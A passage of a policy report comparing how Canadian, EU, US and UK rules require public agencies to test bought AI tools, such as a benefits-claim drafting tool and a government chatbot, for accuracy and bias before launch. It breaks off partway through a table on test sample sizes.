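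The clauses are voluntary, so an authority can change or ignore them, and a supplier with a strong market position can refuse to sign. They also form only part of a contract. The parties fill in the technical details for the product, and the main contract has to deal with price, liability and the buyer's acceptance of the goods. The agency would need to name its own metric and threshold in the main contract and state that it may reject the tool if it doesn't meet them. Otherwise, the agency might have a promise of testing but no clear right to reject a tool that performs badly.

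The lighter version could be useful for the public chatbot, since the Act will not require an accuracy test for it even after 2027. The AI Office may also develop voluntary model terms under Article 25, but those are for contracts between the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its parts, so they would not help an authority that buys a finished product.

### Whether the provider is the right tester

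The case for putting the duty on the provider is strong. The provider knows how the system works and can fix design faults that a benefits agency can usually only report. If 300 towns buy the same drafting tool, one thorough test by the vendor uses effort better than 300 poor ones by town halls, most of which employ nobody who knows how to design a test. The American agencies that GAO studied had the same problem. A duty that applies before the sale also keeps some bad products off the market and places the cost on the firm that profits.

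The provider doesn't know the authority's claimants, and the Act only partly addresses this problem. Article 10 requires data that suit the people and setting of intended use, and Article 9 requires the provider to consider the "presumable context". But a vendor in Munich still has to make many assumptions about a benefits office in Vilnius, and data protection law rightly makes it hard for the office to share its claim files.

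The difference can be large even when the vendor is careful and honest. Suppose the drafting tool gets 2% of ordinary claims wrong, but 12% of claims from self-employed people, whose income is harder to work out. One claim in ten in the vendor's test set comes from a self-employed person, so the tool gets 3% of the test claims wrong, and the vendor declares an accuracy of 97% in the instructions. In the agency's district, four claims in ten come from self-employed people, so the same tool will get 6% of claims wrong, twice the error rate in the vendor's test.

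The agency's own configuration matters too, and the vendor can't have tested it before the sale. In a recital in the omnibus, the legislators acknowledge that what deployers do can cause harmful bias, and give this as a reason to let them process sensitive data to detect it.

Neither the vendor nor the agency can replace the other as tester. The vendor should find and fix the general faults, and the agency should then run a smaller test on its own closed claims, in its own configuration, before caseworkers rely on the drafts. The Act will require only the vendor's test. The simplest remedy would be to add the result of a local test to the fourth item of the impact assessment. The AI Office could include a question about local testing in its template, which would at least require an authority to record whether it had done any.

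## Canada: a scored questionnaire, bias testing and peer review

Before a Canadian federal department uses an automated system in decisions about people, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. One question is whether the department has assessed the system's performance for clients of different genders, ages, races and languages. The department may answer no, but it has to explain why.

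The questionnaire is part of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a Treasury Board policy that has applied to federal departments since 2019. The directive would cover the benefits agency's drafting tool. The government revised the directive in 2023 and 2025. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows the amendments proposed for the 2025 revision alongside the 2023 wording. The current instructions for the questionnaire reflect several of these amendments, such as the requirement that each update to an assessment be approved.

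### How the score works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Most are yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, and many also require a written explanation.

The risk points add up to the raw impact score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which means 62 points or more, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise, the raw score stands. The department then expresses the result as a percentage of 169 to find the impact level. A score of 25% or less is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate impact), up to 75% is Level III (high impact), and anything above that is Level IV (very high impact).

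The table shows illustrative scores for the drafting tool alongside the official maximums. The scores assume that the agency has bought a closed model, serves many disabled and low-income claimants, and uses the tool on every new housing claim.

| Risk area | Main reasons for points | Maximum | Drafting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Public scrutiny, disadvantaged clients, possible fraud | 22 | 12 |
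| System | An outside firm developed it | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | Trade secret, hard to explain | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | Housing benefits | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | Wrong refusals cost claimants money and may last for months | 52 | 26 |
| Data | Personal information, free text, links to other databases | 55 | 30 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **169** | **90** |

Suppose the agency scores 55 out of 77 for mitigation, or 71%. That is too low for a deduction, so the impact score stays at 90 out of 169, or 53%, which puts the tool at Level III.

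Changing two answers could be enough to move the tool to Level II. An official might decide that the tool makes no assessment that requires "judgment or discretion", because the caseworker exercises all the judgment, and that housing support isn't under intense public scrutiny. Neither answer would be plainly dishonest. In an older version of the questionnaire, answering yes to those two questions added 4 and 3 points. If the weights are similar now, answering no to both lowers the raw score to 83, or 49%.

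The agency could also keep the same risk answers and earn seven more mitigation points, bringing its total to 62, the minimum for a 15% deduction. This would lower its score from 90 to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. The deduction can move any project with a raw score between about 86 and 99 from Level III to Level II.

Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but the questionnaire gives some points for safeguards the directive already requires. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes mitigation questions about whether clients will have a way to challenge the decision and whether the department has a documented process for testing its data for bias. A department can therefore lower its impact level partly by promising to follow the directive.

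The Secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to "select the lowest score option". This is sensible for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. For risk questions, however, the lowest score usually means the lowest risk. If the benefits agency never asks its vendor whether the model will keep learning from use, it can get a better score than an agency that asked and found out that the model will.

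The deduction can change a project's impact level, as published assessments show. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had maximums of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation, so a department needed at least 37 mitigation points for the deduction. The Secretariat maintains the questionnaire, and one of its own pilots, which used AI to score job candidates, got exactly 37 points, according to the assessment that the Government of Canada published. The deduction lowered the pilot's raw score from 33 to 28, or from 26% to 22% of the old maximum. That moved it from Level II to Level I, where peer review is not required.

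A federal pay assistant also scored exactly 37, though it would have been at Level II either way. The scheme's sharp cut-off gives departments a reason to aim for it, but two cases don't prove that they do.

### What the directive requires at each level

The score determines which extra duties apply. The Secretariat lists testing among the baseline requirements, so departments must test whatever the score. The table combines the 2023 directive with the amendments proposed in 2024. On the points in the table, the two differ only on approval at Levels I and II.

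| Duty before launch | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks on data quality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publication of the questionnaire results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gender and diversity analysis | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peer review | No | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision by a person | No | No | Yes | Yes |
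| Approval | Assistant deputy minister (added in the 2024 proposal) | Assistant deputy minister (added in the 2024 proposal) | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

In the 2023 text, a department must develop processes for testing the system's data and model for "unintended biases and other factors that may unfairly impact the outcomes". The 2024 proposal adds "accuracy" and factors that may "infringe human rights and freedoms" to the list.

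The addition of accuracy is important. A drafting tool that gets one claim in five wrong for every group of claimants has a serious fault but perhaps no bias. Under the 2023 wording, a department could argue that it didn't have to test for that fault.

Neither version sets a metric, threshold or sample size, or specifies which groups a department must compare. Both require the department to develop processes for testing, but neither requires the system to pass. The duty resembles OMB's in this respect, and the benefits agency could probably meet it with a test as small as the ten-claim example. Canada's wording is better on discrimination, because M-25-21 doesn't require an agency to test for bias. Canada has no counterpart to the EU's rule that a provider must choose its threshold before testing.

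The department must validate that the data are relevant, accurate and up to date. For the drafting tool, this would mean checking that the case database holds current addresses and incomes, and that the model is connected to this year's benefit regulations.

Gender-based Analysis Plus, or GBA Plus, is the Canadian government's method for assessing how a policy or project affects people of different genders, ages, ethnic groups and so on. Under the 2024 proposal, the analysis must cover the system, its data and the likely effect of the final decision. The government recommends breaking the data down by gender and other factors such as disability and race. Where the data don't exist, the department only has to identify the gap. The benefits agency could therefore satisfy the requirement by writing that it has no figures on error rates for disabled claimants.

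If the drafting tool dropped from Level III to Level II, the most important change would be to human involvement. A caseworker must make the final decision at Level III, whereas the tool may decide by itself at Level II. The 2024 proposal would still require people to carry out quality assurance at Level II and be able to override the tool. An agency that removed its caseworkers would have to update the assessment because the system's role would have changed, and the new answers might well push the score back up.

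When software is proprietary, the directive requires the government to retain the right to access and test it, and to authorise outsiders to audit it. This right applies when access is necessary for a specific audit, investigation, court case or similar proceeding. It doesn't clearly cover a routine test before launch, so the benefits agency should add a separate right to pre-launch testing to its contract.

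### Peer review

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains how a department should arrange a review. The department chooses the reviewers, who should normally have at least five years' relevant experience. At Levels II and III it needs at least one expert from any of these groups:

- federal, provincial, territorial or municipal government
- the faculty of a university or college
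- a non-governmental organisation
- a contracted outside firm with relevant expertise
- an advisory board specified by the Treasury Board Secretariat

At Level IV, the department needs at least two experts, who must produce at least two independent reports. The options are otherwise the same, but under the 2023 text any government experts must come from the National Research Council, Statistics Canada or the Communications Security Establishment, the national cryptologic agency. The 2024 proposal adds Shared Services Canada, which runs government IT. It also removes the option of publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting an expert.

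Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, including payment for the review and any earlier work on the system. The guide advises departments to look for reviewers outside their own organisation and to be wary of two departments reviewing each other's systems. These precautions go further than M-25-21, which lets an agency use its own staff as reviewers as long as they didn't help develop the system.

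Reviewers mainly check documents. They confirm the impact level, examine the evidence of bias testing and look for gaps in compliance, "without necessarily replicating the outputs". They should have access to the model "where possible". A reviewer of the drafting tool could read the agency's report on its 500 closed claims and question how it chose them, but would not have to run any of them through the tool. If the agency had tested only ten claims, a good reviewer would probably object. This may be the most useful thing about the rule, because the directive sets no standard for an adequate test and the reviewer is the only outsider in a position to apply one.

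The reviewer can't stop a launch. The department writes a response to the review and may reject recommendations if it gives reasons. It presents the review and the response to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme. Before launch, it must publish the full review or a plain-language summary. It doesn't have to publish its response, so the public may learn that a reviewer found a major problem without learning what the department did about it.

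### Language models and a questionnaire built for other systems

The directive covers language models as readily as older software, but the questionnaire fits them less well.

Some of the questionnaire suits language models. A closed language model is a trade secret, is hard to explain and usually processes free text, and the department has to declare all three. But the question about whether the model is "generative" gives linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes as examples. These are long-established statistical methods for sorting cases into categories, and would be little help to a manager who has just bought a chatbot. The category "content generation" covers systems that "categorize, process, triage, personalize, and serve" content, which seems to describe a news feed better than a program that writes.

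The questions on training data are harder to answer. A department has to state whether the training and testing data represent its clients, and whether the training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination. The benefits agency can answer for its own 500 test claims, but the accurate answer for the model's training data is almost always "unsure", which the form allows with an explanation. The 2024 proposal would make this harder by requiring departments to validate that the data used to train a system are relevant, accurate and up to date, which no buyer of a closed model can do for data drawn from a large part of the web.

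The proposal also requires a department to obtain and safeguard every released version of its system's software components. This is practical for a program installed on government servers or an open-weight model, but a developer that hosts a closed model is unlikely to hand over a copy each time it updates the weights. The department would also struggle to earn the mitigation point for an audit trail that identifies the exact version used for each decision, unless its contract requires the vendor to report versions.

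Another mitigation question is whether the system can produce reasons for its recommendations. This is a good question for a set of decision rules, because the reasons are the rules that the program applied. But a language model can write fluent reasons for almost any recommendation, including a wrong one, and they may not describe how it reached the recommendation. The agency would get credit for a feature that could make caseworkers less suspicious of its recommendations.

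The largest gap is that no question requires a department to report how often the system is wrong. The department must describe the expected effect on its performance targets, the consequences of wrongly including or overlooking someone, and any differences it found between groups. The benefits agency could describe all of this in detail without giving the error rate on its closed claims.

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* lists the Government of Canada's Guide on the Use of Generative AI alongside the directive. As guidance, it can advise departments that buy language models but can't add a mandatory test to the directive. The peer-review guide refers reviewers to the generative AI guide for good practice and documentation when they use generative AI in their own work. Reviewers of a language-model product therefore have little help on what to look for, since the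 peer-review guide's list of technical evidence, such as hyperparameters (settings chosen for training), suits a department that trained its own model.

### What the published assessments look like

Departments have begun to assess tools that do the kind of work language models do. Employment and Social Development Canada uses an AI-generated report to summarise internal records for officers who handle employers' applications to hire foreign workers. According to the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025), officers must still examine all the relevant information independently. On OPM's reading, that requirement would probably exempt the tool in the United States, but Canada's scheme covers it because the threshold is lower. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* has listed the assessment since October 2025.

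Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for its pay assistant shows more clearly how a department answers the questionnaire. The assistant is a prototype that reads cases from a backlog of errors in federal employees' pay, compares them with official procedures and drafts summaries with advice for compensation agents. The department gave the tool a raw score of 54, which the deduction reduced to 46, or 37% on the old scale.

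Some of the department's answers are hard to accept. It rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", although the cases concern whether employees receive the right salary. It rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate, but its explanation was that agents would have less repetitive work and less stress. It did not mention the effect on an employee whose pay stays wrong because the assistant gave bad advice. The department also reported that the tool had cut the time agents spent on a case by an average of 22%, which is useful to know but does not show whether the tool's advice was right.

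In its defence, Public Services and Procurement Canada completed this version while the prototype ran on synthetic data, so nobody's pay was at risk. Testing with production data began in August 2024, according to the department's published release history. The department again reported a raw score of 54 in a later version of the assessment. The first version had already counted personal information among the inputs, which may partly explain why the score didn't rise.

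The same department has since moved to launch a tool that searches pay policies and writes summaries with links to the originals (Public Services and Procurement Canada, *GC HR and Pay*, 2026). The links should help, because an agent can check a summary against the source in a minute or two.

### Whether a public score disciplines departments

The Canadian scheme's greatest strength is that it lets outsiders make these criticisms. The department published each answer with its points, so anyone can see that it rated the economic impact as minimal and ask why. An American claimant can't do this, because OMB doesn't require agencies to publish their impact assessments. The score also has automatic consequences, so an official who wants to avoid peer review has to change specific answers in a public document, which is riskier than writing a vague paragraph in an internal one. Because the department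 should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, it learns early which duties to budget for.

But the department scores its own system. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, says Canada's process relies on self-assessment, as do AI governance tools from Dubai's government and a university in Ghana. Peer reviewers check the answers only at Level II and above, so nobody outside the department has to check the score that exempts a system from review. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a machine-learning tool for Employment Insurance got a raw score of 30 and was placed at Level I, which may be the right level, but the directive did not require an independent expert to confirm it.

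The 2024 proposal adds some supervision. The assistant deputy minister must approve the assessment and, before launch, send the Treasury Board Secretariat a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent. But the same official runs the programme that wants the tool, and the Secretariat doesn't have to approve the summary. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) asks for much more, including continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The group is writing about the most advanced AI systems, which it compares to nuclear power and aviation. Its full demands would be excessive for a tool that summarises pay policy, but requiring evidence before launch would suit the drafting tool well.

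Timing is the other weakness. The 2023 text requires both the assessment and the peer review to be public before launch but doesn't say how long before, so the benefits agency could publish the review the day before it opens the tool to caseworkers. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review and starting it late enough for the reviewer to assess the actual system. By then the agency would have signed the contract, configured the tool and trained its caseworkers. A reviewer who found a serious fault would be asking the agency to postpone a launch it had already paid for.

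## United Kingdom: equality law, transparency records and guidance

UK central government has no general, mandatory algorithmic impact assessment. Departments must publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* describes the ATRS as a standard way for public bodies to publish how and why they use algorithmic tools. Each record has a section listing any impact assessments the body has done for other reasons, but the record produces no score that could trigger further duties.

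The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022), written with the NHS AI Lab, describes an assessment for a proposed national database of medical images. According to the accompanying report, *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare*, companies and academic researchers would complete it when applying for access to the images. The seven-stage process includes an exercise in which applicants think through possible harms, a participatory workshop, a decision on access and publication of the assessment. The process is for developers who want data, so it would not apply to a hospital or benefits agency buying a finished model.

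That leaves a UK benefits agency with general law. Equality law is the strictest part of it for bought software, because of a court case about facial recognition.

### The equality duty and the Bridges judgment

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires a public authority to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. It covers characteristics such as age, disability, race and sex, and applies to everything an authority does. The duty governs how an authority reaches a decision and does not require a particular outcome.

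In April 2017 South Wales Police began a trial of NeoFace Watch, a commercial program that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Bridges, who was not on a watchlist, argued that the cameras had captured his face. With help from the human rights organisation Liberty, he applied for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully (Privacy Laws & Business, *Court of Appeal decides partially in favour of Bridges*). He lost at first. The Divisional Court saw "an air of unreality" in his complaint under the equality duty, because nobody had shown that this program was biased.

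The Court of Appeal disagreed in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* in August 2020. The table sets out the main arguments for the police, the court's answers, and similar arguments that the benefits agency might make about its drafting tool.

| Argument for the police | The court's answer | Similar argument for the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| There is no evidence that this program is biased | The purpose of the duty is to make authorities look | Nobody has reported bias in this model |
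| An officer checks every match | The duty concerns the process, and people make mistakes too | A caseworker reviews every draft |
| An officer's figures show no bias | The figures leave out everyone who did not trigger an alert | An internal check of refused claims found nothing |
| The vendor says its training data are balanced | The police must satisfy themselves and can't delegate the duty | The model card reports good bias scores |
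| It is only a trial | Getting the information is, if anything, more important before or during a trial | It is only a pilot in one region |

The officer's test couldn't have found the problem. He reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and noted that 98.5% of the false alerts concerned people he classed as "white north European". But he didn't know how many people of each ethnic group had walked past the cameras, because the system deleted the data of almost everyone it didn't match. Suppose that 100,000 white people and 300 others had passed. About 205 false alerts among the white people would be a rate of 0.2%, while three among the others would be a rate of 1%, five times as high.

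Paul Roberts, who had worked for a subsidiary of the software's vendor, NEC, gave evidence that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist whose evidence Bridges relied on, replied that this was not enough to rule out bias. The judges did not decide who was right. They accepted that the company's secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did not enable the police to meet their own duty. The police had never tried to satisfy themselves, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the program had no unacceptable bias on grounds of race or sex.

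The court required reasonable steps, and acknowledged that these depend on the context and that the duty "does not require the impossible". It did not prescribe a metric, threshold or sample size, and it did not find that NeoFace Watch was biased.

### How far the reasoning applies to language models

Applying *Bridges* to language models requires only a small inference, because section 149 applies regardless of the technology. Section 149 also has no threshold like "principal basis" or "preparatory task", so it covers the public chatbot, which the American, European and Canadian rules mostly do not cover. If the chatbot gave worse answers to deaf claimants who write in English but whose first language is British Sign Language, the agency would have a duty to look into it.

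The ruling on secrecy in *Bridges* seems to apply almost unchanged to language models. A benefits agency that buys a closed model knows about as much about its training as the police knew about that of NeoFace Watch. A system card is the vendor's own account, so an agency that files it and does nothing more is taking a legal risk.

Jain's remedy, having somebody evaluate the demographic make-up of the training data, carries over less well. This is feasible for photographs of faces but of little use when the training data is a large part of the web. Testing the outputs makes more sense. The agency could take its 500 closed claims, change only the claimant's sex or name, and see whether the recommendations change. It could also compare error rates by age. The police could say that they had deleted the data they needed for testing, but a benefits agency keeps its claim files, so it would struggle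 to argue that such a test was impossible.

How much an authority must do probably depends on what people already know about the risk. The judges relied on evidence that facial recognition programs can be biased. Researchers have since reported bias in some language models, including in a study of English social care, so an authority could hardly argue that it was unaware of the possibility. The duty also continues after the initial assessment, so the authority must reconsider the risk when the vendor replaces the model.

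The main limit of the duty is that it concerns equality, not accuracy. A drafting tool that is equally unreliable for every group would raise no obvious problem under section 149. Nor would a tool that makes most of its mistakes on claims from self-employed people, unless they belong disproportionately to one sex or ethnic group, for example. An authority that considers the evidence rigorously may also decide how much weight to give it, so a bad test result does not automatically prevent a launch under section 149. Other parts of the Equality Act, however, prohibit discrimination itself.

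### Data protection law and automated decisions

The UK GDPR, the main data protection law, requires organisations to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) in some cases, including when they systematically and extensively evaluate people by automated means and base significant decisions on the results. *What else do we need to consider* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, includes "other significant decisions based on profiling" among these decisions. The drafting tool would therefore very probably need a DPIA even though a caseworker makes the decision.

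The ICO also suggests reviewing a sample of automated decisions by hand to look for bias. This isn't clearly a pre-launch test, since a system has to make decisions before anyone can sample them. The benefits agency could run the system on old claims before launch and review those decisions, but the ICO doesn't tell it to.

South Wales Police also lost on their DPIA, which they had written on the basis that their use of the cameras respected the right to private life. The court found that their use breached that right because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the system. The Information Commissioner's barrister had also criticised the DPIA for ignoring racial and gender bias, but the judges considered that point outside the ground of appeal. *Bridges* is therefore weak authority that a DPIA must include a bias test.

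The rules on automated decisions changed on 5 February 2026, when provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. These include informing people about the decision, hearing their representations, and letting them contest the outcome and ask for human intervention. The safeguards help a claimant after an automated refusal, but none of them requires the agency to find out beforehand how often the system will refuse claims wrongly.

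The new articles apply only to significant decisions with no "meaningful human involvement". The ICO's guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), counts a refusal of housing support as significant. The regulator expects a human to review every case rather than only spot-check, and to consider the relevant data, understand the system's limitations and have the authority to change the outcome. This is close to OPM's distinction between independent review and ratification.

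Caseworkers who approve drafts without opening the files could therefore unintentionally turn the benefits agency's process into automated decision-making. This is serious for disability claims because an organisation may base an automated decision even partly on health data only in two cases. Either the person gives explicit consent, or there is a basis in contract or law and a condition of substantial public interest also applies. The agency therefore has another reason to test before launch whether its caseworkers catch planted errors.

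Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) to produce a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) advises organisations to start assessing their use of AI now, including tools they buy. The draft guidance will inform the code, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

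### What the transparency record asks about testing

The ATRS is mandatory for central government departments, and for arm's-length bodies that provide public services or routinely deal with the public. According to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), they must publish a record, or show how they plan to, for any tool that significantly influences decisions with a public effect or interacts directly with the public. Both of the benefits agency's tools are in scope. Other public bodies, such as local councils, may take part voluntarily. Police forces don't have to publish records either, because policing is operationally independent of the government, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to a request for information.

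This obligation comes from government policy, not an Act of Parliament. It has some force because a department must explain how it is meeting the commitment when it seeks approval for digital spending that the government rates as high-risk or subject to central control. However, a department that says it is not meeting the commitment is not automatically refused approval.

In the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the field most relevant to testing is "model performance". Under the guidance, the public body chooses its own metrics, which may concern accuracy, privacy or computing efficiency. It should also describe "any bias and fairness evaluation" it has done and how it addressed the problems it found. Other fields cover the datasets used in development, human review, risks, and impact assessments such as the data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

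The guidance gives the example of a fictional council that uses an algorithm to allocate school places. The council measures demographic parity, which is whether children get their preferred school at similar rates whatever their sex or religion. It requires a score above 0.85 and reconfigures the model if the score is lower. It also counts how often staff override the algorithm and how many parents appeal successfully. Real records this specific would be more useful than most documents the American rules require. However, the word "any" also lets a body report that it has done no evaluation.

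The guidance estimates that a record takes three to five hours to write once the team has the information, which is reasonable for describing a test but not for running one. If the vendor holds the information, the guidance encourages the public body to ask for it and explain why transparency matters, but does not give the body a right to an answer.

The Government Digital Service has since updated the template. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in Government, May 2025) covers changes to suit language models and off-the-shelf tools. Published records already include some language models, such as the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator*, which drafts fraud risk assessments from documents that users supply. Bodies should publish a record when they pilot or deploy a tool and keep earlier versions of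 the record internal, so outsiders can't normally comment on a test until the tool is in use.

### Procurement law and the advisory documents

The Procurement Act 2023 is binding and covers purchases that began on or after 24 February 2025. It regulates how public bodies run competitions and award contracts. It contains no specific duty to test AI, but it does not stop public bodies from making a test part of the competition. The UK government's *PPN 017* (2025), a procurement policy note on AI, confirms that buyers may ask and score questions about AI that relate to their requirements, if they comply with procurement law and explain the scoring in the tender documents. The benefits agency could therefore have each bidder's chatbot answer the same 200 questions about housing support and award marks for correct answers.

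The note is advisory and deals mainly with bidders who use AI to write their bids. One of its three sample questions asks whether the product on offer uses AI, which could reveal, for example, that a video-conferencing package includes automatic transcription. But buyers should not score the answers, and none of the questions asks whether anyone has tested the AI.

The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, published in early 2025 to replace its generative AI framework, is also advisory. The newer *Data and AI Ethics Framework* is advisory too, and it comes with a self-assessment tool, according to Data in Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025).

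The government's AI testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, is more useful to an official who has to design a test. The Central Digital and Data Office's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) explains that teams need to both test the whole system and evaluate the model. For the chatbot, a system test might show that it can't access the current benefit rates, and a model evaluation might show that it misreads them. The framework also covers bought systems, but it is expressly "not a checklist or a rigid standard", and departments don't have to use it.

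In September 2026 the UK government published another advisory document, the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*. Teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two. The result depends heavily on how a team words the risk. If the drafting tool gets 3% of recommendations wrong, the risk that any one claimant gets a wrong recommendation is below 5%, which the toolkit classes as "rare" and scores 1. But over 10,000 claims the tool will make about 300 wrong recommendations, so it is almost certain to wrongly refuse somebody, and that risk scores 5 for likelihood. With an impact score of 4, the same tool scores either 4 or 20 overall. Unlike Canada's score, neither figure triggers a legal duty.

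The toolkit encourages teams to measure accuracy and bias, but its example of a metric for language models is BERTScore, which measures how closely a text resembles a reference text. BERTScore can rate "the claimant is eligible" and "the claimant is not eligible" as very similar, even though they have opposite meanings.

### A duty that somebody has to enforce

The equality duty grew out of a duty on race that Parliament created in 2000, after the inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence criticised institutional racism. It has adapted well to new technology, covering facial recognition and now language models without any amendment to the Equality Act. It applies even if a vendor calls its product a summariser or an agency calls its launch a pilot. The EU, by contrast, wrote detailed rules for AI and then postponed them because the technical standards were late.

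But enforcement depends largely on somebody going to court. South Wales Police started their trial in April 2017, and a court ruled more than three years later that they had breached the duty. Bridges had the support of a national organisation, and his case concerned cameras in public places. A claimant refused housing support by an official may not know that a language model drafted the recommendation, let alone whether anyone tested it. She could learn about the tool from an ATRS record, which is perhaps the record's greatest practical value, but she would still need a lawyer and time.

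Regulators offer an alternative to lawsuits. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate whether a body has complied with the duty and issue a notice requiring it to do so, and the ICO enforces data protection law. Neither regulator approves a benefits tool before launch. According to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026), critics have threatened the ICO with legal action and accuse it of ignoring thousands of complaints.

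The duty is vague, which makes the problem worse. Sanchez-Graells argues in *Governing the Assessment and Taking of Risks in Digital Procurement Governance* that impact assessments without clear standards lead to inconsistent approaches of varying robustness and increase the need for specialists. A department that compared results by age and sex and one that only wrote two pages about fairness could both believe they had complied. The second would probably learn it was wrong only if somebody challenged it.

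The government could improve this without a new Act. Its spending controls already require some departments to account for their transparency records before they get the money. On the same form, departments could be required to state what bias and accuracy tests they will run before launch, what results they will accept, and who will check the figures. A department that planned no tests would have to justify that to an official before any claimant had to challenge it in court.

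## Whether the accuracy checks are strong enough

The rules in the four jurisdictions give no figures that an official could use to set an accuracy test for a language model. OMB and the EU's AI Act call for an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which leaves the official to decide what counts as an error, how many questions to ask and how many errors to accept.

### What counts as an accurate answer

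Suppose a student asks a benefits agency's chatbot whether she can claim help with rent. The answer is correct if it agrees with the rules in force that day. Only someone who knows the benefit rules can judge that, so developers often also run an easier check on whether the chatbot's source supports the answer. GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot, searches official guidance for relevant passages and instructs a language model to answer only from them. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) defines groundedness as strictly following the retrieved content, and the developers score it separately from factual accuracy.

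An answer can pass one of these checks and fail the other. An answer that repeats last year's rent limit from an outdated page is grounded but wrong, while one the model produced from memory may be right even though no retrieved passage supports it. An agency that measures only groundedness will miss every error that comes from its own outdated pages.

Omissions are harder to score. LITRG, a UK group that explains tax to people on low incomes, asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back their winter heating payment (*The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026). The chatbot answered no, which is right if the pension is the person's only income. But the charge depends on total taxable income, and other income could take them over the £35,000 threshold. The reply later suggested checking this, but not everyone reads past a confident first sentence. A tester should probably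 count an omission as an error if it could change what the person does next, but not if the chatbot only leaves out an office's opening hours.

Sometimes the chatbot should decline to answer because the guidance doesn't cover the point, or ask a question because the person hasn't said enough. But declining too often is a fault. A writer for Which?, the UK consumer group, asked GOV.UK Chat several times how to reduce inheritance tax and never got a direct answer.

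According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the chatbot was 90% accurate and answered 88% of questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, then out of every 100 questions within its scope, about 79 got an accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate one and 12 got none, so an agency that published only the accuracy figure would leave out the unanswered questions.

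### What a model card leaves out

Many of the benchmark questions behind a model card's scores are on the web, often with their answers, and developers train models on web text. A model's training data may therefore include the test questions, in which case its score partly measures memorization. Developers try to remove known test questions from the training data, but reworded or translated copies are hard to find.

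Even an honest score measures only the model, while the agency is launching a whole system built around it. The Government Digital Service raised GOV.UK Chat's accuracy from 76% to 90%, and credits the work of its data scientists as well as better models. The team divided web pages into coherent sections, prioritised current documents, sorted questions by type before answering them and rewrote the model's instructions. The model's developer could not have reported the effect of this work on a model card, because the changes were to the system around the model.

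### How many questions are enough

If the chatbot gets 3 of 100 test questions wrong, the best estimate of its error rate is 3%, but the true rate could easily be higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty, and here it runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. A chatbot with a true error rate above 8.5% would make three or fewer mistakes less than 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate below 0.6% would make three or more less than 2.5% of the time.

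The table shows how the interval narrows as the test gets longer if the error rate stays at 3%. The last column converts the interval into wrong answers for a service that handles a million enquiries a year. That is not a large service, since some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, according to the UK government's announcement *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*.

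| Test result | 95% interval for the true error rate | Wrong answers in a million enquiries |
|---|---|---|
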